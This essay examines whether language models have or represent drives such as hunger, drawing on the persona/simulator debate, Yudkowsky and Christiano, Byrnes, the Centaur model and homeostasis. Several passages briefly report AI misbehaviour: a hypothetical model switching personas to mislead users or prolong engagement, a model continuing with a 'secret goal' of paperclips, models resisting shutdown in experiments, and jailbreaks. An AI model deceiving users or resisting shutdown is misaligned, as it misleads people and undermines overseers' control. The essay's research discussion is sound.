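
On one of the intermediate views, a system could pursue an aim that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user even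 though Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. A system could similarly switch between characters to keep users talking for as long as possible, even if none of the characters wanted that.

An aim might also belong to the story. If the model is writing a plot in which a decent person slowly goes bad, the Assistant may become corrupt without ever having planned to. The earlier example of the well-fed novelist and his starving character is a milder case, since the novelist's wishes affect what happens to the character, who knows nothing about them.

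Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that most goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. Second, if a network can already simulate people pursuing goals, training is likely to adapt that ability to produce a helpful assistant before building something new, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But these reasons could weaken as post-training grows. Networks that started with no knowledge of people have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, and their pursuit of victory can't come from a human character.

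Their observations are mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it continued with what looked like the technical data at the end of a programming file, much as a base model might. This output showed no sign of a hidden agent behind the Assistant.

A second test is harder to explain if the model is a neutral engine. It used a message from a user who is about to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant will work out a probability with dice, and on tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the side with the pleasant task persisted across 50 versions, which used different tasks and varied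 which side that was. The base version of the same model usually gave each side about half the probability.

A coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant likes, so post-training had changed the model's predictions about something outside the character. Someone who believes in the shoggoth could say that the model has adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own. Marks and colleagues point out that the Assistant's traits might instead have spread to everything the model writes, or that the model might have learned to expect stories in which things go the Assistant's way. They don't think the result shows which explanation is right. It does seem to rule out the strictest version of the neutral engine, in which post-training changes only the Assistant. But the message was still formatted as part of a dialogue with the Assistant, and the same test inside a football report would be stronger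 evidence.

### The letter-writer's hunger and the Assistant's wishes

All these accounts allow a base model to have a functional model of hunger without having a drive of its own. The machinery would be active while the model wrote the letter and inactive if the next document was a tax form. So the lack of a drive of its own is no evidence against the base model having a functional model of one.

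There is also no direct evidence for one here, because none of these writers tested hunger. Marks and colleagues say that a model must maintain a psychological picture of the Assistant, including its goals and desires, to simulate it. They base this partly on how models behave and partly on studies of their internal activity. In one study they cite, researchers found patterns that are active when people in the training text are secretive or sarcastic, and adding these patterns to the model's activity made the Assistant behave the same way. This is good evidence that internal representations of a character affect what the character does. But secrecy and sarcasm are traits, and a trait, unlike hunger, need not fade when a character gets what he wants.

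Unlike the letter-writer, the Assistant persists, because developers have the same character answer nearly every user. A wish attributed to the Assistant could therefore influence a recipe, a piece of code and a conversation about grief on the same afternoon. Anyone who saw only the product in use could easily mistake this for a drive of the model's own. The difference shows when the model writes as somebody else, so the cat poem and the coin are more informative than anything the Assistant says about itself.

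### Imitation without an imitator

In *Imitation and Large Language Models* (2024), Éloïse Boisseau objects to the vocabulary, denying that models imitate or simulate in a strict sense. The ordinary meaning of the words gives this view some support, since a mimic watches another person and tries to resemble him. If imitation requires that sort of intention, it is odd to hold, as Shanahan and colleagues do, that a model has no intentions and yet plays parts.

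They would presumably reply that role-play is a metaphor, and they do advise moving between several metaphors without relying on any single one. janus chose the word "simulator" to avoid implying an actor behind the character. A weather simulation has no intentions, but it contains numbers for pressure and moisture that change roughly as the real quantities do. If a language model simulates a hungry man in this sense, something in it should change roughly as his hunger does. Calling the model a simulator therefore implies something about what it represents internally, unless the word is only a metaphor.

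In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that developers asked models to play a character, the Assistant, that hardly anyone had written. No real conversations with such an assistant existed when the first ones were made, and the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless describes very little of the assistant's character. On nostalgebraist's account, most of the Assistant's noticeable traits come either from early, perhaps thoughtless, choices by developers or from the model's attempts to fill in what they left out. What people write about chatbots then enters the training text and adds more detail to the character.

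Drives are among the things left out. Someone can be helpful out of kindness, ambition or fear of being replaced. These people behave alike in an ordinary conversation but differently when helping would go against their own interests, so a model that has to predict the unusual case needs to guess which of them it is playing. An example from Marks and colleagues shows how it may guess. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. The phrase already implied a secret goal, so the answer shows where the model gets missing details and isn't evidence that it had been pursuing paperclips.

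One reader of *the void* replied that Anthropic gives Claude a much fuller character by training it to match a written description of its values. The same reader noted that some models resist being shut down in experiments, although the Assistant, when asked, says it wouldn't. This is a difficulty for any account that explains a model's behavior only by the Assistant's character.

Kind (2025) responds in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are emptier than they like to think. An improvising actor plays several characters in one evening, and many people talk differently at work and at home. The comparison works for manners and perhaps for opinions, but less well for hunger. As another reader of nostalgebraist's essay pointed out, people get hungry whichever character they are presenting, and they tend to choose characters that will get them what they need. The swindler wrote to Anna as a starving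 man because he wanted her money, whereas a base model will write the same letter because someone gave it the first few lines.

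## The view that a predictor need not work like the person it predicts

A base model can write the hungry man's letter without being hungry. It might do so through steps like the man's own, or by a method he would never use. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that we should expect an unfamiliar method. He accepts that a good predictor has to infer the thoughts behind a text. But inferring someone's thoughts is a different task from having them, and in his view a harder one, so he would be surprised if a system trained to do it ended up thinking as people do.

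Yudkowsky was mainly answering people who believed that a system trained on human text could never become smarter than the humans who wrote the text. The claim about human-like thinking is one sentence near the end of his essay, but the examples before it also apply to hunger.

### Working backwards from the words

Yudkowsky uses a list of numbers to show that a text can be far harder to predict than to write. Each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" could have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them in a few seconds, but a predictor sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer's computer would still finish almost at once, while no known method would let an ordinary computer recover the factors in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either.

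In the letter to Anna, too, the man writes about onions because he is hungry, and he never has to infer that he is hungry. The predictor has to infer his hunger from the tea and the onions, and this would not be easier if the predictor were hungry too.

Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a person who makes up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Any sounds would do, so the speaker can't get the last word wrong. Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has ever posted online, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its training loss on that word would be about 1.6, compared with 11.5 for a predictor that considered 100,000 nonsense words equally likely. Reducing the loss that much would take extraordinary knowledge of this one speaker, which Yudkowsky does not claim any existing model had.

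Yudkowsky thinks it is wrong to picture such a mind as a general-purpose impersonator with a small extra part that decides whom to impersonate, even though it could play the speaker convincingly on stage. In his view, identifying the speaker so precisely is the hard part, and saying "mongo" is easy. He compares the predictor to a toolmaker who can predict how to chip a flint handaxe. She knows a lot about flint and reasons about it with a brain that is nothing like a stone. She does not have a mind that behaves like flint, plus a minor faculty for choosing which handaxe to be.

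The comparison is weaker when people predict other people, because their brains are similar. A well-fed reader of the letter can imagine being hungry and notice what she would want to write about, using a drive she already has. But a network starts training with random parameters and has no appetite to draw on, so it is closer to the toolmaker than to the reader.

A system might therefore predict hungry people very well and contain nothing that works like hunger. Actuaries similarly use age and smoking habits to predict how many policyholders will die next year, without modelling anyone's heart. A language model could have learned that people who have had only tea for several days mention food every few lines and stop soon after a meal. It would need to attribute hunger to the man, or at least class him with such people. But it wouldn't need an internal quantity that builds up over the days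 or competes with his interest in chapter four. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to assume that a good predictor must have a functional model of hunger, but it doesn't rule out such a model.

### Whether the task settles the method

Several people who replied to Yudkowsky's essay agreed that predicting human text can reward greater-than-human intelligence, but objected to his conclusion from this. A later reviewer complained that the essay's title is about what GPTs are, while its arguments are only about the task that developers set them.

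In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote that he too expects such systems to think in ways very unlike humans. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or *via* predicting what a person would say. In the second case, the model copies steps that people take, and those steps lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people. The loss function does not determine which happens.

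Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the imagined person's answer is more accurate, some of the model's ability comes from following human steps. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, because models pick up a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

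He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction tells us much about real models. In a variant of rock paper scissors, you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you choose yours. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games could be choosing at random.

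Christiano's distinction is easier to apply to reasoning than to hunger. People often write down the steps of an argument, so a model can learn to produce the same steps in the same order. When hunger makes chapter four seem dull to the writer of a letter, the letter contains only the results of that process, not its steps. A model that copied every written step would still need some way to predict those results.

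Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected to the claim that predicting text is a harder task than being human. He argued that part of what a human brain does is predict its sensory input and reduce the errors, and that with unlimited resources this task is about as hard as predicting the internet. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which requires a brain to have a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions. He said that people and language models differ in the data they predict, how they are built and the limits on their resources, and that these differences could lead a model either to think as a person would or to predict a person in a highly non-human way.

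Kulveit therefore asks how a system with limited resources would best use them. He divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process behind it, while random errors are hard to predict and rarely worth the effort. If the hungry man trades his watch for a loaf of bread, the bad bargain is systematic. A model could predict it, and many others, if something like hunger influenced the choices it predicted for him. If he misspells "Thursday", the error is probably random.

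The best reason in the exchange to expect a functional model of a drive is that one rising and falling quantity could replace many separate rules about hungry people. But nobody in the exchange measured how much of a network's capacity either method would use. Hunger also affects only some of the words in a text. Another commenter, Ward A, noted that the loss weights all pieces of text equally, so in a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the word "rainy" counts as much as the name of the country. A model with limited capacity might do better to use it for grammar and geography than for appetite.

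### Imitation without wanting

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems that would learn as brains do, compares how language models imitate people with how people imitate each other. When a person listens to a friend, her brain predicts sounds, but when she speaks, it sends commands to her larynx and mouth. Her brain has no simple way to turn a predicted sound into a command to the larynx. Byrnes argues that if she ends up talking like her friend, it is therefore because she wants to, whether or not she is aware of it. People are also selective about whom they copy. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person she admires does it, and less likely if a person she despises does.

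A base model needs no such motive. It learns in training that "onions" is probably the next word, and that same probability makes "onions" the likely output when it generates text. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) writes that humans and animals do not and cannot imitate in this way. A model can therefore write a letter full of longing for food without even wanting to sound hungry.

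Byrnes also describes how an agent can understand a desire without sharing it. In one example, someone sees Ahmed stand in a queue and then get an ice cream. She learns what Ahmed wants and how he got it, but if she has no interest in fitting in with other people, she will join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Hunters similarly work out what an animal wants before they kill it. Byrnes expects future systems that learn from reward alone to treat people's desires as facts to use in the same way.

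Byrnes thinks today's language models are different. He writes that when a model learns to behave as people do, the desires and habits that produce the behaviour "come along for the ride". He rejects Yudkowsky's argument on this point in a footnote to the 2026 post.

His reasons are mostly about where a model's abilities come from. He guesses that a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a certain difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after all its post-training. On a logarithmic scale, about 95% of that improvement comes from learning to predict text. But even if the figures are right, they only show that the model got its abilities from human writing. It may still not use them in a human way, just as an actuary's tables come entirely from records of human lives but don't work like human bodies.

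Byrnes acknowledges that a model may not generalise as people do, and mentions the death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety training. He also expects his account to become less accurate if developers rely more on training by reward.

In the discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he describes another limit that affects drives more directly. He says a language model can imitate Joe as he is today and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. It is not good at imitating the change from one to the other, at least not in a way that would carry over to a new subject. Similarly, a model might write well as a starving man and as a man who has just eaten without having any process that turns one into the other. Hunger should be an easier case than learning mathematics,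 because stories contain many meals. But if the model has learned only what people are like before and after meals, it can distinguish the two states without having a functional model of hunger.

### A model of ten million human choices

Psychologists have had a similar argument over Centaur, a system that predicts what people will choose in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe making it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. About 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices in these experiments, for example between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss,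 so Centaur learned to predict people's choices rather than the text of the instructions.

The researchers held back 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur's average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person made, while Llama gave 0.56 and the specialised models gave 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

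Centaur also predicted people's choices better than specialised models when the experiments changed. It had learned one task as a story about spaceships looking for treasure, and when the story was about magic carpets instead, its loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model. When people had three options instead of two, its loss was 0.42 against 0.98. These results make it unlikely that Centaur had only memorised particular experiments. But none of the kinds of experiment that Binz and colleagues list is about appetite or fear, so Centaur's success is at most indirect evidence about drives.

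In one test, Centaur predicted moves in simple economic games made by people and by an artificial agent with matching statistics. It predicted 64% of the people's moves correctly and 35% of the agent's. Human volunteers had also found the agent harder to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have picked up on things that are important for human cognition. It may have, but it had also learned from millions of human choices, as well as from the human writing in Llama's training text. This familiarity with human behavior could explain the gap in accuracy even if Centaur does not work like a person.

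### Accurate predictions from different machinery

The most direct criticism came in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. They praise the collection of experiments but deny that Centaur contributes to a theory of the mind. They argue that Binz and colleagues did not test the model severely enough, and that it lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. They report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or after simple changes to an experiment. They add that even a model that passed such tests would not necessarily teach psychologists anything, because "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation".

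*Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* (University of Bristol, 2025) reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. These findings are compatible with another result from Binz and colleagues. People take longer over choices that could easily go either way, and a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their response times, compared with 75% for one based on Llama's. Centaur's probabilities indicate which choices people will hesitate over, but Centaur itself, like most language models, does the same amount of computation for every token. A model could similarly predict the effects of hunger without being hungry.

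A case study by Binz and colleagues shows, perhaps unintentionally, how little accurate prediction reveals about how a predictor works. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters, to find choices that a simple strategy had failed to predict, and then improved the strategy. The resulting formula combines two rules of thumb, counting the favourable ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. The two predicted people's choices about equally well, but they can hardly both work the way people do.

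Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a tool for developing theories, and they used it as one, so part of the dispute is about how much they claimed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) challenges the inference that a model that replicates people's behaviour shares their mental mechanisms, and recommends examining more closely what such a model learned from its training data. Centaur can beat the specialised models on some tasks even when it never sees the instructions, so some of its success must come from patterns in the choices themselves rather than from understanding what the participants were trying to do.

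For many of its predictions, Centaur is also given the participant's earlier choices, so it can pick up changes in the participant's behaviour directly from them. Generating a whole series of choices is harder, because Centaur then has only its own earlier choices to go on. Binz and colleagues ran three tests of this kind and found that Centaur resembled people. In one, it scored 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for human participants. But Musslick and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour it generates diverges from human data. AlphaFold, the system named in their title, predicts the shapes of proteins, and it too is useful without following the process by which a protein folds.

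A model that predicts a hungry man's real letter one word at a time can tell from the sentence he has just written about chapter four that his hunger has faded. When the model writes the letter itself, it has no such sentence to rely on and must produce the change from hungry to fed on its own. Long letters that a model writes without help are therefore better evidence that it has a functional model of a drive than a low loss on real letters.

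A model's predictions would be better evidence that it represents hunger if the situation separated hunger from its usual signs. Suppose a man with a fever hasn't eaten for two days, but the smell of onions coming through the window makes him feel sick. A model that relied on the number of missed meals would predict that he asks for a plate. A model that had learned more about illness would predict that he closes the window, though it might have learned this from text about fevers rather than from having anything that works like an appetite.

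## The view that a drive needs a body or a need to regulate

The feverish man closes the window because illness has changed how his body responds to food. A language model has no body that could fall ill, and some neuroscientists and psychologists think this matters more than how well the model predicts. They hold that drives exist to keep an organism alive, and that a text can describe this function in great detail without performing it.

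### Keeping a quantity within bounds

Homeostasis requires a quantity that can change, a range it should stay in, a signal of how far it has strayed, and an action that brings it back. For example, after a night without food, a healthy adult has roughly 70 to 100 milligrams of glucose in every 100 millilitres of blood. If the level drops, the pancreas releases the hormone glucagon, which makes the liver release stored sugar. If it climbs after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, and muscle and fat take up the excess. The person doesn't notice these adjustments, but the stores eventually run down and only eating will refill them, so the body also has to change the person's behaviour. It does this through hunger, which responds to the stomach, the fat stores and the time of day as well as to blood sugar.

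A diary might reveal little of this, as a toy example shows. A man has a store of energy with a target of 100 units, and the store falls by 4 units an hour.

error = 100 − store

One man eats a 32-unit meal whenever his store falls 32 units below its set point of 100, which happens every eight hours. A second man eats every eight hours because a canteen bell rings, however full his store is. Their diaries list the same mealtimes, so a model trained on those diaries couldn't tell the men apart. If each man then eats a double meal, the first man's store rises from 68 to 132 and he doesn't eat again for sixteen hours, while the second man eats again after eight.

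Text can therefore carry information about the loop, but mainly when something disturbs it and the writer mentions both the disturbance and what followed. Most people don't write down most of their meals, and they don't write down the number 68 either.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, draws a distinction close to Yetman's between fitting the world and changing it. Like Kulveit, he treats the brain as a predictor of its own sensory signals, and he thinks it can reduce its errors in two ways. If it predicts a cat but the signals fit a cushion, it revises the prediction. If it predicts normal blood sugar but the signals indicate a low level, revising the prediction could be fatal, so the prediction acts as a set point and the brain removes the error by getting the person to eat. The brain can also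 act in advance, for example by briefly raising blood pressure as a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Physiologists call this allostasis, meaning stability through change.

A base model in training reduces its errors only in the first way. If it predicts "onions" and the letter mentions stamps, the letter doesn't change. When the model writes the letter itself, it can have the man eat, but this only adds words about a meal. There was no low quantity outside the text for those words to raise.

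### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they propose building machines that regulate their own condition much as organisms do. They suggest that such a machine might acquire a source of motivation and something equivalent to feeling. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they reason that a robot has no use for feelings while people keep its wires connected and its temperature comfortable. Sensing its own condition wouldn't help either, unless something could damage the robot. They therefore favour soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the robot's "skin" would threaten what is inside and give the robot a reason to repair itself.

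By this reasoning, a language model is like the well-maintained robot. Engineers keep its servers powered and cool, and what it writes about hunger has no effect on the electricity supply. However, Man and Damasio were proposing a design and had no machine of that kind to test.

Seth goes further and suggests that life itself may be necessary for consciousness. A living cell continually rebuilds the material it is made of, whereas a car factory makes cars, not car factories. But a system could represent a drive in any of the four senses without being conscious. Seth also admits in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that he has no conclusive argument and that he holds a minority view.

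His point about simulation is more useful here. A simulated digestive system digests nothing, but a computer that plays chess really plays a version of chess, because the game consists of turning positions into moves. Hunger resembles both. A program could decide when to look for food and what to give up for it, because those decisions turn information into choices. Being short of food is more like digestion. A functional model of hunger needs only the decisions and a simulated shortage. A drive of the system's own seems to need a real shortage, or at least something that serves the same function.

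The thing being regulated probably does not have to be alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Man and Damasio themselves point to Ashby's homeostat, a mid-twentieth-century machine that showed some ability to restore its own stability.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, tries to specify what an artificial substitute would need. A battery level, a damaged sensor or an overloaded processor could count, provided the system monitors it over time and it changes what the system attends to and does without a written prompt. One objection is that if an emotion is whatever plays a certain causal role, a written description of a low battery could also count, as long as it controlled attention and planning. Zare accepts this in principle, but points out that a model can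 ignore such a description, contradict it a few words later or lose it when someone changes the instructions, whereas a flat battery stops the machine regardless.

"I have eaten nothing since Tuesday" is a description of this kind. Twenty pages later, a model may lose track of it and have the man take a cheerful walk, with no consequences. A real body would keep getting weaker whether or not he mentioned it. Current AI agents could come closer to Zare's standard than a letter does. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, and that stopped running when the money ran out, would depend on a balance it couldn't change just by describing it differently. It would still have to respond to that balance in the right way, since an agent can depend on a balance and ignore it.

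### Fear without a body

Amit Goldenberg and James Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, don't think a system needs a body to have emotions. They say it could have them without facial expressions, a racing pulse or even conscious feeling, but it must do two things that emotions do.

One function of emotion is to interpret situations, which psychologists call appraisal. It includes judging whether an event is new, whether it matters to one's concerns, whether one can control it and who caused it. The same barking dog can frighten a postman and delight its owner because they appraise it differently. The other function is to reorganise processing in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and biases memory towards threatening details.

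Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for interpretation in Anthropic's study of emotion representations in Claude, because the model picks up the emotional significance of a conversation. They call the evidence on reorganisation "mixed", which is hard to reconcile with their unqualified conclusion that Claude's processing isn't reorganised.

Anthropic found a consistent internal pattern for each emotion concept, but a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent or specific brain regions for individual emotions. People seem to construct fear somewhat differently each time, so Goldenberg and Gross think a stable fear pattern looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like an emotional process.

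This is the weaker part of their case. A researcher who looks for what a model's activity has in common across many frightening passages will find something consistent, even if the activity also varies a great deal between passages. And if emotions don't need a biological substrate, it is odd to treat activity that is more consistent than a brain's as evidence against a model having them.

Goldenberg and Gross base their argument about reorganisation on the forward pass, the single run through the network's layers that produces the probabilities for one token. They say that the structure of this computation is fixed, so an emotional representation can only influence the output as any other feature of the context does. The structure is fixed, but the model's attention within it varies, because a transformer calculates from the text how much weight to give each earlier word. A frightened person's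 brain doesn't rewire itself in the second after a bear appears either, although chemical signals do change how its cells respond.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) measured these weights in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. While the model was writing a reply, emotion-related words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. The important words in a message about plumbing might also attract more attention, so this result doesn't show narrowing. To show narrowing, a researcher would need to place the same neutral details, such as the colour of a door, in a frightening passage and a calm one, and find that the model gave them less weight in the frightening one.

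Faster decisions are harder to look for in a language model, because it does a fixed amount of computation per token. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers can vary how much it writes. If a threat made it choose an answer sooner, its written reasoning would be shorter.

Goldenberg and Gross's own example of a non-biological emotion suggests looking for emotion in a model across many forward passes rather than in a single one. They write that when a group of people faces a common threat, its collective attention narrows, it decides faster, and the changes last through the episode. The fear is distributed across the group rather than contained in any one body. A model on a long task also goes through many steps that affect one another. It may run thousands of passes, with later ones using the text and some of the stored internal results from earlier ones. If the model notes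 early on that the deadline is close and the tests keep failing, that note can affect every later pass. Something like alarm could then last for an hour, even though each pass takes only a moment.

That answers the objection in principle, but it isn't evidence that models behave this way. Goldenberg and Gross ask for sustained changes across several parts of the system's processing, and a persistent note about the deadline might only be acting as an instruction. Removing the cause could help distinguish the two. A hiker's heart keeps pounding for a few minutes after he discovers that the bear is a cardboard cutout. If a model kept missing unrelated details after learning that the deadline had moved, then gradually recovered, the comparison with fear would be much stronger. If the effect vanished as soon as someone deleted the note, Zare's complaint about written descriptions would apply.

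Even a lasting state might belong to a character, if it appeared only while the model was writing frightened people.

### What models know about bodies

If text conveys some parts of human experience better than others, models should agree with people more about those parts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two surveys, one of 829 participants and the other of 3,500. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. Six measured how much people experience it through particular senses, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the feet, hands, mouth, torso and head.

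Xu and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the bodily scales, the models generated objections that they had no body and couldn't experience anything through it, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each word. They then checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's about as closely as two people's ratings match each other.

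| Kind of scale | Comparisons (scales × four models) | No evidence that the model fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

All six good results on sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest either that writers describe movements less often than sensations or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

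One of the sensory scales was interoception, people's sense of the inside of their own bodies and the sense most relevant to hunger. The survey used "hungry" as one of five clear examples to show raters how the sensory scales worked. On interoception, GPT-4 fell short of the human standard by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 1.84 for GPT-3.5, 3.46 for PaLM 2 and 4.06 for Gemini. GPT-4 had also trained on images, and Xu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this from other differences between the models. Still, the result is good evidence that text, or text with pictures, can teach a model which words relate to the inside of the body, though it doesn't show that the model can tell how hungry a particular person is.

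These models date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models rated 751 nouns on scales such as emotion, taste and movement. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89 based on agreement between people.

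The results were very different when the prompt didn't specify what was relevant. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. People mention feelings and other internal states fairly often in this task, but the models mentioned them less and gave more words associated with the noun. No model's pattern of answers had a correlation above 0.37 with the human pattern, where the ceiling was about 0.97, and larger models weren't reliably better.

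The models seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do unless the question calls for it. This could matter for the letter to Anna, which contains no question about how the writer's body feels. But listing properties of "justice" is a different task from continuing a letter, and predicting letters gives a model practice at predicting what writers mention without being asked.

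### What each drive leaves on the page

Neither study tested drives, but the results, together with how hunger, fear and ambition work, suggest that text leaves out the most about hunger and the least about ambition. This ranking is an inference, and GPT-4's score on interoception makes it less certain.

Text is good at conveying the parts of hunger that people notice and talk about. Stories and memoirs describe missed meals, people selling a watch for bread and the contentment after dinner. Physiology textbooks explain the loop that regulates hunger and name its hormones. But text usually omits the state of that loop in a particular person at a particular moment. Two men who have had only tea for days may differ in body fat, illness and how used they are to fasting, and neither is likely to mention any of it. Writers also tend to say less about chewing and swallowing, which end hunger, than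 about the conversation at the table. A researcher could test how much is missing by collecting diaries from people who wear glucose sensors and measuring how well a model can recover the readings from the diaries.

Fear depends more on things outside the body, and writers tend to describe those. A reader of a story about a hiker and a bear learns how near the bear is, whether the hiker can get away and whether she has met one before, which are the facts she would use to appraise the threat. Text also reflects some of the ways fear reorganises thought. If fear favours threatening details in memory, a witness will describe the gun in much more detail than the room. A pounding heart and tense muscles appear in the text only if the writer mentions them. The timing of fear is also harder to learn from text, because people don't write while they are running from a bear. Most accounts come from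 people who have since calmed down and know how it ended, so a model trained on them may learn how people remember fear better than how it changes from second to second.

Text leaves out less of ambition than of other drives, because ambition consists largely of comparisons and plans, which people make in words. A solicitor might write, "Hartley made partner at thirty-four, and I am thirty-six." His sentence contains three of the four parts of a regulating loop: the target, his present position and the size of the gap. No diary entry describes the regulation of blood sugar as fully. When he later complains that Hartley now has a seat on the board, the reader can see that the target has moved. Success seldom ends ambition because its targets move in this way.

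People hide their ambitions, as David did when Linda asked him for a reference. A writer may not say how badly he wants the partnership or how it feels to lie awake over it, but his choices over several years can reveal much of this, even if he denies it.

Ambition differs most sharply from hunger in the fourth part of the loop, the action that reduces the gap. For ambition, that action is often a piece of writing. A model that writes "I ate the soup" doesn't reduce anyone's hunger, but it can write an application for a better post that the solicitor can send.

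## Whether accurate prediction forces a drive to be represented

A language model can learn about a drive from text only through the words that the drive changes. A perfect predictor could ignore hunger if it had no effect on what people write, but would otherwise have to account for it somehow. Computational mechanics, a branch of statistical physics, describes exactly what such a predictor must track.

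### Histories with different futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study processes that produce one symbol after another, as a letter-writer produces words. They sort the possible histories of a process into groups. Two histories belong to the same group if every continuation, of any length, is exactly as likely after one as after the other:

P(future | history A) = P(future | history B), for every possible future

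They call these groups causal states, and they prove that a predictor loses no accuracy by storing only which group the past belongs to. They also prove that any predictor that does equally well must distinguish histories from different groups. Of all the best predictors, the one that stores only the group needs the least memory, which they measure as the average number of bits needed to specify the current group.

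Suppose two versions of the letter to Anna differ only in whether the woman downstairs has brought up a plate of food. The man will probably write differently from then on, so an optimal predictor must distinguish the two versions. If the versions instead differ only in whether he wrote "frying onions" or "cooking onions", and nothing he writes later depends on it, an optimal predictor doesn't need to retain which phrase he used.

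However, a predictor can distinguish more histories than it needs to and still be optimal. In the extreme case, it keeps the whole text. A transformer can look back at every word in its context, so it has all the information it needs before it has learned anything about hunger. It still has to turn those words into the right probabilities, and the theorems don't specify how. If a model compresses three days of tea into something like a level of hunger, it must be because its capacity is limited or because training tends to find such solutions.

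### A hungry writer in numbers

Suppose a writer is either hungry or fed, with equal probability at the start. His state stays the same from one sentence to the next with probability 0.95. A sentence mentions food with probability 0.30 if he is hungry and 0.05 if he is fed. A reader sees the sentences but never the state. This process is called a hidden Markov model.

Before reading anything, the reader should expect the first sentence to mention food with probability 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. If it does, Bayes' rule gives the new belief that he is hungry:

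P(hungry | food) = (0.50 × 0.30) / 0.175 = 0.857

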